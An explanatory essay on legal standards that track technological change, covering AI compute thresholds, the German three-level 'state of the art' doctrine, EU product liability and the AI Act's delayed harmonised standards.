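# Legal standards that track a moving technological frontier

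## Why do laws about technology need a way to change?

Laws about technology govern machines and methods that often did not exist when the legislature wrote them. Lawmakers have long dealt with this by tying a duty to something outside the statute that changes on its own or that an authority can change. In the European Union, a factory's emission limits follow the best pollution controls its industry can afford, and a company that stores personal data must take account of the state of the art when it chooses its security measures. Each is a moving standard: a legal duty, or the test of whom it binds, whose content changes as technology changes without the legislature rewriting it. Such standards date back to at least 1874, when Britain's Alkali Act required chemical works to use the "best practicable means" against noxious gases.

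Fixed requirements are unusually hard to maintain for artificial intelligence. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the federal government on AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). No publicly known model had used that many, so the threshold would apply only to later, more powerful models. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, but President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, which Governor Newsom signed later that year, covers models above the same threshold.

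By the end of 2026, a good part of the frontier fell below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification from Anthropic that the figure covers every stage of training. Another contributor to the thread pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's strongest models to exceed the threshold, so a 10^26 test may still cover those. But it misses others that a drafter in 2023 would have wanted to include, because the drafters used computation as a stand-in for ability and developers have since learned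 to get more ability out of each operation.

The abilities of AI models have grown very quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported results from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They measured the length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. This length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. The tasks are largely software work, and better programming by models does not make a duty to keep records outdated, for example. The parts of a law that become outdated are those that name a technique or a quantity.

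Some laws about technology become outdated before they are finished. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the final text was published in July 2024. The Council and Parliament's changes to the proposal included a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, according to *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline from the European Parliament's research service.

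### Rules, standards and what each costs

Legal theorists call a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed a standard. Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when their content is decided. With a rule, a legislature or agency decides which speed is too fast before anyone acts. With a standard, a court decides afterwards whether a particular driver went too fast on a particular road. Precision is a separate question, a point Kaplow (2012) returned to in *General Characteristics of Rules*. Both a rule and the test that a court eventually makes out of a standard can be crude or elaborate.

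A rule takes more work to create, because lawmakers have to do the research and settle the arguments in advance. A standard takes more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court would decide, often with a lawyer's help, and the court then has to resolve the questions the legislature left open. The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question will arise. Writing a rule saves work overall if the question will come up thousands of times, but the effort may be wasted if it never does.

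Suppose that a precise rule costs 100 to write, in any unit of money, that a vague standard costs nothing to write, and that the standard costs 1 more than the rule each time somebody has to apply it. After 100 cases the rule has earned back its cost, and every further case is a gain. With 20 cases a year, that takes five years. Now let the technology change so that the rule is useless after two. It has saved 40 against an outlay of 100, and the vague standard would have been cheaper by 60. Put generally, a rule is worth writing if

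cases per year × years of useful life > cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost per case under the standard.

Fast-moving technology shortens the useful life, and with it the case for precision.

The result changes again if an agency can update the rule every two years at a cost of 10, instead of starting over at a cost of 100. The deficit of 60 then shrinks by 30 in each later two-year period, so the rule breaks even after six years, only one year later than a rule that never aged. The figures are invented, but they show why lawmakers create ways to revise rules. If updates are cheap enough, rules can be precise even where technology changes quickly.

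The sum leaves a lot out. "Cases" has to include every occasion on which a developer works out whether the law applies, most of which never reach a court. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, which keeps the number of cases low and favours a vague standard, but a wrong guess by one of them could cost far more than 1. The sum also assumes that whoever writes the rule can find out what a sensible precaution costs. AI developers usually know this better than any agency, and under a vague standard they have a reason to make precautions look more expensive than they are.

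Kaplow argued that when people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to act in line with it than with a standard whose content is settled only after they act. Courts protect a related interest through the principle of legal certainty, which holds that people must be able to know what the law requires of them before they act. But an obsolete rule continues to bind people who no longer need to be bound, and it misses others whom it should cover. Lawyers call these faults overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness, and the 10^26 threshold is underinclusive when applied to the models of 2026.

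In Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards, a "standard" is a vague command, whereas a technical standard is a document of specifications, such as the dimensions of a plug or a procedure for testing software. A moving standard can be precise. If an agency revises a numeric limit every January, the limit in force on any given day is a rule in Kaplow's sense.

### What can move

A law can leave open whom it binds, what they must do, or when the duty starts.

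The 10^26-operation threshold determines whom a law binds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, called such thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to provide for changing both the metric and its value over time. An agency that can only replace 10^26 with another number cannot stop counting operations and start testing what models can do. The report also warned that early design choices tend to fix the path of later policy, which is a reason to write the power to change the metric into the law from the start.

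A law can instead cover a fixed set of companies and let what it requires of them change over time. If developers must test their models for dangerous abilities using up-to-date methods, their duty stays the same but the work needed to meet it changes, because a test that was adequate last year may miss what this year's models can do.

Start dates can move too, and the AI Act shows two ways of doing it. Its rules for high-risk systems rely on technical standards that European standards bodies were supposed to deliver by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and the next one. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules begin to apply a set time after it found that standards and other aids were ready, or by a fixed date at the latest. The Council and Parliament preferred fixed dates. In May 2026 they adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed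 the rules by a year or more, partly because the standards were late, as the European Parliament explains. The Commission's proposal would have made the start date a moving standard, whereas the postponement was done through ordinary legislation. It took a little over six months from proposal to adoption, which was quick by EU standards; the original Act had taken three years. This is some evidence that a legislature can keep a law current by itself when it wants to.

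Start dates matter for revisions as well as for new laws. The transition period is the time between a change in a standard and the date people must comply with it. For a developer in the middle of building a model, the length of this period may matter more than how often the standard changes.

### Pointing to a text that others revise

Many laws leave the technical detail to a document that somebody else writes and updates. A static reference to that document names a specific edition, such as the third edition of a testing manual. When a fourth edition comes out, the law still requires the third until a lawmaker changes the citation. A dynamic reference includes later revisions, so the fourth edition becomes binding as soon as it replaces the third.

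A static reference to one edition of a manual lets a company read its obligations today and rely on them, but the company may end up using a method that engineers have abandoned. A dynamic reference, which follows each new edition, avoids this but weakens accountability. The people who revise the manual can now change the law, though they may work for a private body that voters can't remove, and the legislature has in effect approved revisions that haven't been written yet. American federal agencies may use only static references when they incorporate an outside publication into their regulations, so a later edition has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation.

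### Four designs

Four designs recur across environmental law, product safety, export control and AI.

A state-of-the-art clause requires people to match a level of technical development without describing that level or citing a document that does. The duty changes without announcement as engineers learn more, and a court or regulator may decide only afterwards what the level was on the relevant date.

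Under best-available-technology rules, a regulator studies which methods of preventing pollution work best at a cost the industry can afford, then sets emission limits based on them. The limits change when the regulator completes a new study, so companies can usually anticipate a change.

An EU law can let the European Commission supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts through delegated acts. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting before it takes effect.

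A revisable numeric threshold is a set value of some quantity, such as the speed of a computer, that a named authority can change. Anyone who can measure the quantity knows which side of the threshold they are on, but the threshold stays the same until the authority changes it, however much the technology advances.

A delegated act is a way of changing a standard, whereas state-of-the-art clauses, best-available-technology rules and numeric thresholds are kinds of standard. A single law can therefore use both. The AI Act, for example, contains a numeric threshold and empowers the Commission to change it by delegated act.

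### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act treats AI systems, meaning finished products and services, separately from the general-purpose models that many of them run on. It sorts systems by risk. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires some others to be transparent with their users, and leaves the rest alone.

A system can count as high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already covers, or a safety component of one. It can also count as high-risk if its use is listed in an annex to the Act, which covers fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, control data quality and make human oversight possible. Under the 2026 amendment, these rules start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

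General-purpose models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies build them into their own systems. Since August 2025, their providers have had duties, mainly to document the models and respect copyright. The Act adds duties for models with systemic risk, its term for models so capable that their failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm. Their providers must also evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Negotiators agreed on that threshold in December 2023, and there is now dispute about how well it fits later models.

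That number measures training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second instead measures the speed of a chip or a computer.

For many models, a rule of thumb is that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). The factor is six because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training program corrects it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes about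 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold but probably makes little difference to what the model can do.

A developer can do this arithmetic before training begins, which is a large part of why the measure appeals to lawmakers. The formula fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It fits the reinforcement learning that follows less well, because the model also uses operations to generate its own attempts at a task. A law that counts compute therefore has to specify whether the total includes those operations.

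## What does a duty to follow the state of the art require?

A hospital in the EU must take the state of the art into account when it chooses how to protect patients' records. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, imposes this duty but does not list the measures a hospital needs or define "state of the art". In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of ‘State of the Art’*, Schmitz found that EU laws on network security, telecommunications, medical devices, radio equipment and machinery do not define the term either. Schmitz argues that legislators leave it undefined on purpose, to allow for improvements.

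As a legal standard, "state of the art" usually requires less than it suggests in everyday speech, where it means the newest thing anyone has built. The best-known attempt to define how much less comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor.

### The Kalkar decision

Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence for a nuclear plant only if the applicant took "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a reactor at Kalkar, in North Rhine-Westphalia. It was a fast breeder, which runs on plutonium and can produce more nuclear fuel than it uses. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to revoke the permit. On appeal, the state's higher administrative court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology. According to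 the summary in *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), the judges thought the Act violated the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law insofar as it allowed fast breeders. They referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It agreed that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, but found that parliament had done so by passing a statute that permitted nuclear power, including fast breeders, and set the conditions for a licence. It added that parliament might have to reconsider that policy if unforeseen developments called it into question.

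The court then considered the complaint that the wording was too vague. The Act was meant to protect people from nuclear accidents, and the best possible protection improves as knowledge grows. If the law had listed specific safety devices, an operator who had installed them all could have ignored a better one invented a year later. Rigid rules would therefore be "regression at the expense of safety", while open wording gave what the court called dynamic protection of fundamental rights.

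The court left it to the licensing authorities, and to judges if a dispute arose, to settle what parliament had left open. It considered the authorities better equipped than parliament to keep adjusting safety measures. It accepted some legal uncertainty where parliament would otherwise have to choose between impractical rules and no rules. The authorities did not have to rule out every conceivable accident, but they had to keep the probability of one as low as possible, and the more serious the potential harm, the lower that probability had to be.

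This reasoning is most convincing where an authority checks a plant before it starts operating. The licensing authority could tell the builders at Kalkar what they had to do to meet the current state of science. A hospital needs no licence for the security software it buys, and may discover only after a data breach that its measures were inadequate. The court was also comparing open wording with rigid rules, so its argument is weaker against detailed limits that an agency revises every few years.

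Despite the ruling, the reactor never obtained an operating licence. Its builders finished it in 1985, but the party governing North Rhine-Westphalia had decided to give up nuclear power. The project ended in March 1991, according to *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*, a history of the reactor.

### Three levels of technology

The Kalkar judgment compared three phrases that German legislators use to tie a duty to technical progress. Lawyers have since treated them as three levels, each more demanding than the one before.

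The least demanding phrase, "generally accepted rules of technology", requires a court or agency to find out what most practitioners in the field accept. Prussia's legal code of 1794 already obliged builders to follow the accepted rules of their trade, as the German gas and water association DVGW notes. A published technical standard, such as one from the German standards institute DIN, is good evidence of what practitioners accept, but a party can rebut it. The German occupational safety commission KAN's *Standardization and the state of the art* explains that practice may have overtaken an old standard, as the Federal Court of Justice recognised in 1998, and that a new standard may not have proved itself yet. Accepted rules always lag somewhat behind technology, because a method has to spread before a majority accepts it.

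"State of the art" does not require majority acceptance. German emissions law defines it as the level of development of advanced processes, facilities or ways of operating that appear suitable in practice. A method can therefore qualify even if only a few advanced companies use it successfully. BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office, looks to national and international standards and to comparable methods that have worked in practice as evidence of the state of the art. It lets companies use a different measure if it protects equally well. In EU product law, harmonised standards are also important evidence. The state of the art is harder to prove than accepted rules, because a judge can't settle the question by asking what most practitioners do and may have to decide between engineers who disagree.

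The Atomic Energy Act uses the most demanding level, "state of science and technology". The evidence for this level is the latest research, and a precaution can be necessary before anyone sells it. KAN describes the level as what is technically feasible at present, whereas Schmitz includes the latest scientific knowledge whether or not engineers can put it into practice. Schmitz's stricter reading fits the Act better, because the Act makes a licence depend on every necessary precaution. If nobody can build one of them yet, the authority has to refuse the licence.

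Judges leave much of this assessment to the executive. In a 1985 case about a planned reactor at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court held that courts should not replace the authorities' evaluation of scientific disputes with their own. *Biblis Klagebegruendung*, a court brief from IPPNW, a physicians' group that opposes nuclear power, quotes a later decision that relies on this ruling.

A measure can pass through all three levels as it ages. It starts as research and becomes state of the art around the time it reaches the market, so one company's product launch can change another company's duty. The measure joins the accepted rules once most practitioners use it. Later it may lose their confidence and become unusable.

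### Encryption at each level

Suppose the hospital sends patient records to a laboratory over the internet. The two computers first have to agree on a secret key. Classical methods rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any useful time, but a large enough quantum computer could. Such a machine would also threaten records sent today, since an attacker can copy the encrypted data now and decrypt it years later. Post-quantum methods rely on other problems, which cryptographers expect to be too hard for quantum computers as well. BSI advises combining them with a classical method where possible, an arrangement called a hybrid, so that an attacker has to break both.

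If the law required only compliance with generally accepted rules, the hospital could use a classical method alone for as long as most practitioners considered it adequate. The hospital could prove that they did by citing a current technical standard and showing what other hospitals do.

If the law required the state of the art, the hospital would have to ask whether hybrid encryption was on the market and had been shown to work in practice, regardless of what the majority did. UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (April 2025), slides from an Austrian IT company, rated post-quantum encryption as not yet state of the art, in an example constructed to illustrate the rating method. Other evidence points towards a change. The United States has published a standard for a post-quantum method and Britain recommends it, according to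 Fraunhofer AISEC's *Developments in PQC*. Germany asks users with very high security needs to switch by 2030, and by 2032 it recommends classical key agreement only as part of a hybrid. A hospital that asks in 2026 has no certain answer, but medical records stay sensitive for decades, which is a reason to switch early.

If the law required the state of science and technology, the hospital would need the hybrid as soon as the latest research showed it to be necessary, even if few products offered it. If a cryptographer published a convincing attack on the post-quantum half, the hospital would have to replace that half or stop sending records. BSI warns that progress in codebreaking can come at any time, so this could happen without notice.

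### How to identify the state of the art

Companies that have to meet the middle level need a way to identify it. In 2015 the German IT security association TeleTrusT set up a working group to help them do so, because legislators had not turned "state of the art" into technical requirements. The group's first guide dates from 2016, according to TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*. As UNINET presents the method, the guide rates each security measure on how widely leading experts recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice. Measures rated low on both belong to science and research, and those rated high on both belong to the generally accepted rules. The state of the art lies between them, beginning when a measure enters the market but having no sharp upper end. It includes multi-factor login, which requires something like a code from a phone as well as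 a password.

The guide has no legal force, but auditors, buyers and supervisory authorities often refer to it, according to *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a note by the law firm Clyde & Co on the June 2025 edition. This gives companies something concrete to plan around, but it also gives influence to the people who write the guide. Schmitz points out that when industry associations define the state of the art for their own members, they have an interest in getting their existing practice approved, and outsiders may not learn what criteria they used. Many contributors to the TeleTrusT guide, by contrast, work for companies that sell security products or services, which gives them a reason to declare too much to be state of the art.

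Governments can involve themselves more directly. In Germany, operators of critical infrastructure and their associations can propose security standards for their sector, which the national authority approves. France has set security rules by ministerial decree. Both methods are quicker than passing a new law, and they let companies know in advance what will satisfy the authority.

Schmitz proposes that EU law adopt the German three-level test because it doesn't depend on any particular technology. The test would at least place the state of the art above common practice and below untested research. But German case law doesn't bind the EU's courts, and even German lawyers disagree about whether the state of the art requires the best measure on the market. Schmitz thinks it does, but the German law firm reuschlaw, in its guide for software makers, *Mandatory updates?*, says a method must have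 undergone some testing but doesn't have to be the best available.

Part of the disagreement may come from the definitions. German standards bodies use one, quoted by the Bayerische Architektenkammer (Bavaria's chamber of architects), that refers to consolidated findings of science, technology and experience but has no equivalent of the word "advanced" in the emissions law. The official guide to the EU's 2006 machinery directive gives a more practical test, as KAN reports. A safety solution meets the state of the art if it uses the most effective technical means generally available on the market at a reasonable cost, given the price of that kind of machine and the seriousness of the harm. Manufacturers don't have to use solutions still in development.

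This test is harder to apply because laws word the standard differently. DVGW cites a count of about forty such phrases in German legislation and considers the variety itself a source of legal uncertainty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models avoids part of the problem by defining "state of the art".

### How the state of the art differs from best available techniques

EU law defines a similar term, "best available techniques". Schmitz quotes the 2010 directive on industrial emissions, in which "best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. A technique is "available" if it has been developed on a scale that lets the industry use it under economically viable conditions and the operator can reasonably get access to it. "Techniques" include both equipment and the way a plant is built, run and closed down. Germany's emissions law uses both "best available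 techniques" and "state of the art", and legal commentators broadly agree that its state of the art is at least as strict.

The terms "best available techniques" and "state of the art" treat cost differently. A technique that an industry can't afford is not "available", so the first definition excludes it. The GDPR lists cost separately from the state of the art, alongside the risk to the people whose data a company holds. In Schmitz's reading, the state of the art is therefore the same for a village clinic as for a university hospital. The clinic may still choose a lesser measure if the better one would cost too much for the risk it removes, but it has to justify that choice.

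They also differ in who determines what the standard requires. Regulators use best available techniques to set emission limits for factories. Under the GDPR, each organisation has to assess the state of the art itself and risks a fine if it gets this wrong. It also has to repeat the assessment, because the duty to build privacy into a system applies both when the organisation chooses its methods and for as long as it processes the data. Sales law is less demanding on this point. According to reuschlaw, German courts generally judge whether goods are defective as of when the risk passes to the buyer.

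### When common practice is no excuse

A court can require available technology even where no statute mentions the state of the art. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale struck off the New Jersey coast and two of the barges sank. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932), a judge on the federal appeals court in New York, had to decide whether the tugs were unseaworthy because they had no working radios. The crew had brought some of their own receivers, but these were broken, so the tugs missed the weather forecasts that had helped persuade four other tows to take shelter.

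Only one tug company routinely equipped its boats with radios, so the owner could say that it had done what was usual in the trade. *The T.J. Hooper*, Whitney's abridged version of the opinion for economics students, includes the judge's reply that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A suitable radio cost little, was reasonably reliable and gave the barges a great deal of protection. The court held the tugs liable.

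The owner would not have been liable under the generally accepted rules of the trade. The reasons for holding it liable are close to the test in the EU machinery guide, which also depends on whether an effective device is on the market at a reasonable price. Hand wrote that some precautions are so important that omitting them is inexcusable even if everyone does it. But the case didn't depend on this, because some tugs did carry radios and the trade had no settled custom either way. The court ruled in July 1932, more than four years after the storm, and a lawyer asked in 1928 whether the tugs needed radios could only have guessed.

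### When the state of knowledge is a defence

In these examples, technical progress adds to a company's duties, but in product liability law the limits of knowledge can excuse a company. Under an EU directive of 1985, producers must pay for the harm that their defective products cause, even if they were not at fault. But a producer escapes liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence.

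Britain's Consumer Protection Act worded the defence differently, making it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered the defect. The European Commission sued because it thought this wording brought back the question of fault, which the directive had removed. In *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice said that the test is the most advanced knowledge in any field, provided it was accessible at the time, rather than the industry's usual safety practice or what the producer happened to know. A rival's secret test results would presumably not count, whereas an article in a major scientific journal would. The judges recognised that accessibility would be hard to interpret and left the difficult cases to national courts. They dismissed the Commission's action, partly because the Commission could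 not cite any British judgment that had applied the defence wrongly.

The test for the defence is close to the state of science and technology, the highest German level. In a 2009 judgment cited by reuschlaw, Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied that level to product liability. A manufacturer can therefore follow the state of the art and still lose the defence if published research had already revealed a defect that usual product testing would miss.

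The defence can fail if the risk was already known in general. *A v National Blood Authority*, a 2001 English case, involved 114 people who had caught hepatitis C, mostly from blood transfusions. Suppliers knew that some donated blood carried the virus but could not tell which. In the judgment, which Legal Guide's *Product Liability II* reproduces in part, the judge called the defence an "escape clause" and refused to extend it to a known risk merely because nobody could detect it in a particular bag.

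### Software that its maker can still update

The 1985 directive fixes the relevant knowledge on the day a product goes into circulation. This suits a kettle better than software that its maker updates every month. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and expressly counts software as a product. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes.

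The new version of the defence refers to knowledge when the product came onto the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. Suppose a company releases a program in January 2027 and researchers publish a new way of attacking it in March 2028. Under the old rule, the company could argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness at the time of release. Under the new one, that argument will probably fail if the company could still update the program in March 2028. The word "or" leaves a little doubt, but the reference to control would have no effect if a company could always rely on the earlier date.

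A company also can't escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after release, if the cause was software within its control or the lack of an update needed for safety. It has to correct dangers that come to light. But a product is not defective merely because a better product or version exists, so the company doesn't have to match every improvement its competitors make.

The European Union allows member states to abolish the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so, and may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. They must notify the Commission of a new measure and wait up to six months before adopting it.

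An AI company's liability depends largely on how courts interpret control. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it at any time, so new research on the model's weaknesses will keep counting against the developer. The developer's position is less clear once customers have downloaded a model and run it themselves, because it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so this uncertainty mainly affects companies that release downloadable models as part of their business.

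## What happens when product rules depend on technical standards?

EU law requires in general terms that toys do not endanger children, and a technical standard describes a test in which a laboratory pulls on a teddy bear's eyes with a set force. If the eyes stay on, the authorities presume that this part of the toy is safe. The toy maker therefore knows how firmly to attach the eyes. A hospital choosing security software under the GDPR has nothing comparable to rely on.

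The AI Act applies the toy maker's method to high-risk AI systems. The method gives companies a clear target once the standards exist, but most of the AI standards don't exist yet, and in 2026 the EU postponed the duties that were supposed to rely on them.

### From a broad requirement to a specific test

Until 1985 the European Community tried to write technical details into its directives. Member states had to agree unanimously, and some directives took a decade or more. Under the New Approach, which replaced this method, legislation sets only broad "essential requirements", like the one for toys.

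The Commission then asks one or more of three European standards bodies to turn the requirements into specifications and tests. CENELEC deals with electrical products, ETSI with telecommunications and CEN with most other things. All three are private associations. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, draft the text, and national standards bodies collect comments on it and vote. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that it reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

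This citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a product following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities. A company may use its own method instead, but then it has to show that the method meets the requirements. A company that follows part of a standard gets the presumption only for the requirements that part covers, as the Commission noted when it revised its request for AI standards.

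Technical progress reaches the rules through the standards committees, which decide what methods are good enough and revise their standards every few years. The Commission cites a dated edition of a standard, which makes the citation a static reference. When a committee publishes a better edition, the old one normally keeps its legal effect until the Commission cites the new one and withdraws the old.

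Delays can occur at every stage. The Commission may be slow to make its request, the committee has to reach consensus, and the Commission may reject the result. The standards bodies face no penalty for missing a deadline. Some product laws let a manufacturer certify its own product only if it has applied harmonised standards. Without them, it has to pay a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a government, to examine the product. When a standard is missing, manufacturers may therefore have to wait for an assessor and may also be unsure what the law requires.

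### Late standards for connected devices

The EU had faced the same problem with radio equipment shortly before the AI Act's standards fell behind. The Radio Equipment Directive covers almost everything that sends or receives radio signals, from phones to baby monitors. In October 2021 the Commission adopted a delegated act that applied cybersecurity requirements to devices that can connect to the internet. These devices had to avoid harming networks, and many also had to protect personal data or guard against fraud. The requirements were to apply from 1 August 2024.

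The Commission formally requested standards in August 2022, with a deadline of September 2023. CEN and CENELEC needed more time. In July 2023 the Commission adopted a second delegated act, which moved the start date to 1 August 2025, and gave the standards bodies until June 2024. They published three standards, the EN 18031 series, in August 2024. The Commission cited them in January 2025 but withheld the presumption from some products, including devices that let the user go without a password. Manufacturers then had six months to test their products against the cited text.

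Under the directive, manufacturers can self-certify for these requirements only if they follow cited standards. If the Commission had kept the original date, every maker of a connected doorbell or toy would have needed a notified body. The standards arrived before the postponed date, but for another year shops could sell new devices that did not meet the requirements. The standards committee was not the only cause of the delay. The requirements were adopted 33 months before their original start date, and the Commission took nine of those months to request the standards.

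### Are harmonised standards law?

Two rulings of the European Court of Justice have treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, although following them is voluntary and the organisations that write them sell copies.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), case C-613/14, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a harmonised standard. Private bodies had written the standard, but the European Commission had requested it, supervised its development and published the reference that gave it legal effect. Ireland's Supreme Court had referred the question in a dispute over a Dublin youth centre, which James Elliott Construction built on crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture, and the building cracked. The supply contract relied on the Irish version of the standard.

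The court also held that the presumption exists so that goods can circulate freely within the EU, and that it did not bind the Irish courts when they decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the contract. An AI company that follows a harmonised standard could presumably satisfy a regulator and still lose a case against a dissatisfied customer.

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission rejected the request to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which hold copyright in the texts. The EU's General Court upheld that decision, but in March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment (case C-588/21 P). It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law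 to know their rights and obligations. It did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, and the case concerned access on request rather than free publication.

The rulings let a small AI company ask to read a standard instead of buying it, but they may also have delayed standards. If a cited standard is part of EU law, the Commission is responsible for its content, and it has checked drafts more strictly since 2016. Industry associations have blamed these checks for a backlog of finished standards waiting to be cited.

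### The AI Act's missing standards

Article 8 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet a list of technical requirements, taking into account their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires a risk management system, and under the Act's preamble, companies should choose their risk measures in light of the state of the art. "Generally acknowledged" suggests a standard closer to what most practitioners accept than to the more advanced German levels. Courts have not had to interpret the phrase because the duties don't apply yet.

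A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must meet the Act's requirements for an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sufficiently representative training data. The Act doesn't specify an acceptable error rate or how to measure errors. The harmonised standards were supposed to make these requirements testable. Without them, the company has to choose its own test and defend it to a regulator who may prefer a different one.

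CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021, and the Commission formally requested the standards in May 2023. The final text of the Act appeared more than a year later, so the committee spent that year drafting standards for a law that Parliament and the Council were still changing. It missed its April 2025 deadline. According to the European Parliament, the Commission updated its request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which the committee also missed. The new deadline was only two months after the updated request, so the committee had little chance of meeting it.

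The committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within organisations, published in December 2023. The Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to adamleonsmith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly designed to help an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the Act protects the people whom an AI system might harm.

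The first standard approved was EN 18286, which covers quality management, the internal procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its systems. The draft dates from 30 October 2025, according to *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, an analysis by the law firm CMS. CEN and CENELEC approved the final version in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. The Commission's citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. That was 41 months after the original request, and the other standards were still in development.

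EN 18286 mainly supports compliance with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The recruitment company can use the standard to show that it has a procedure for testing accuracy, but not that its software is accurate enough. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", but also calls it one of the first building blocks, with standards for other areas, including risk management, cybersecurity and logging, still to come.

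EN 18286 took almost a year to get from public draft to citation. That delay hardly matters for a standard on internal procedures, but a standard for testing whether an AI system can resist attack could be partly outdated by the day it is cited, because new models bring new weaknesses and new ways to exploit them.

If a standard is late, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, and these carry the same presumption. But the Commission should first consider whether the standard is late because it is technically complex, according to the preamble as reproduced by Springlex. Complexity plausibly explains much of the delay in AI standards, so the Act favors waiting in the cases where companies most need an answer.

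### A start date tied to the standards

The duties for listed uses such as recruitment were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a plan to link the start to the availability of help with compliance, which could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. Duties for the listed uses would begin six months after the Commission decided that enough help existed, and duties for AI in regulated products twelve months after. If the Commission made no decision, the duties would begin anyway, on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

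| High-risk systems | AI Act of 2024 | Commission's proposal | Regulation 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after the decision, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

If the Commission had made its decision on 1 February 2027, the recruitment company's duties would have begun on 1 August 2027. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference, because the final date would have come first. The company could count on six months' warning and a latest possible date, but it could not have known in early 2026 which year's budget would have to cover the work.

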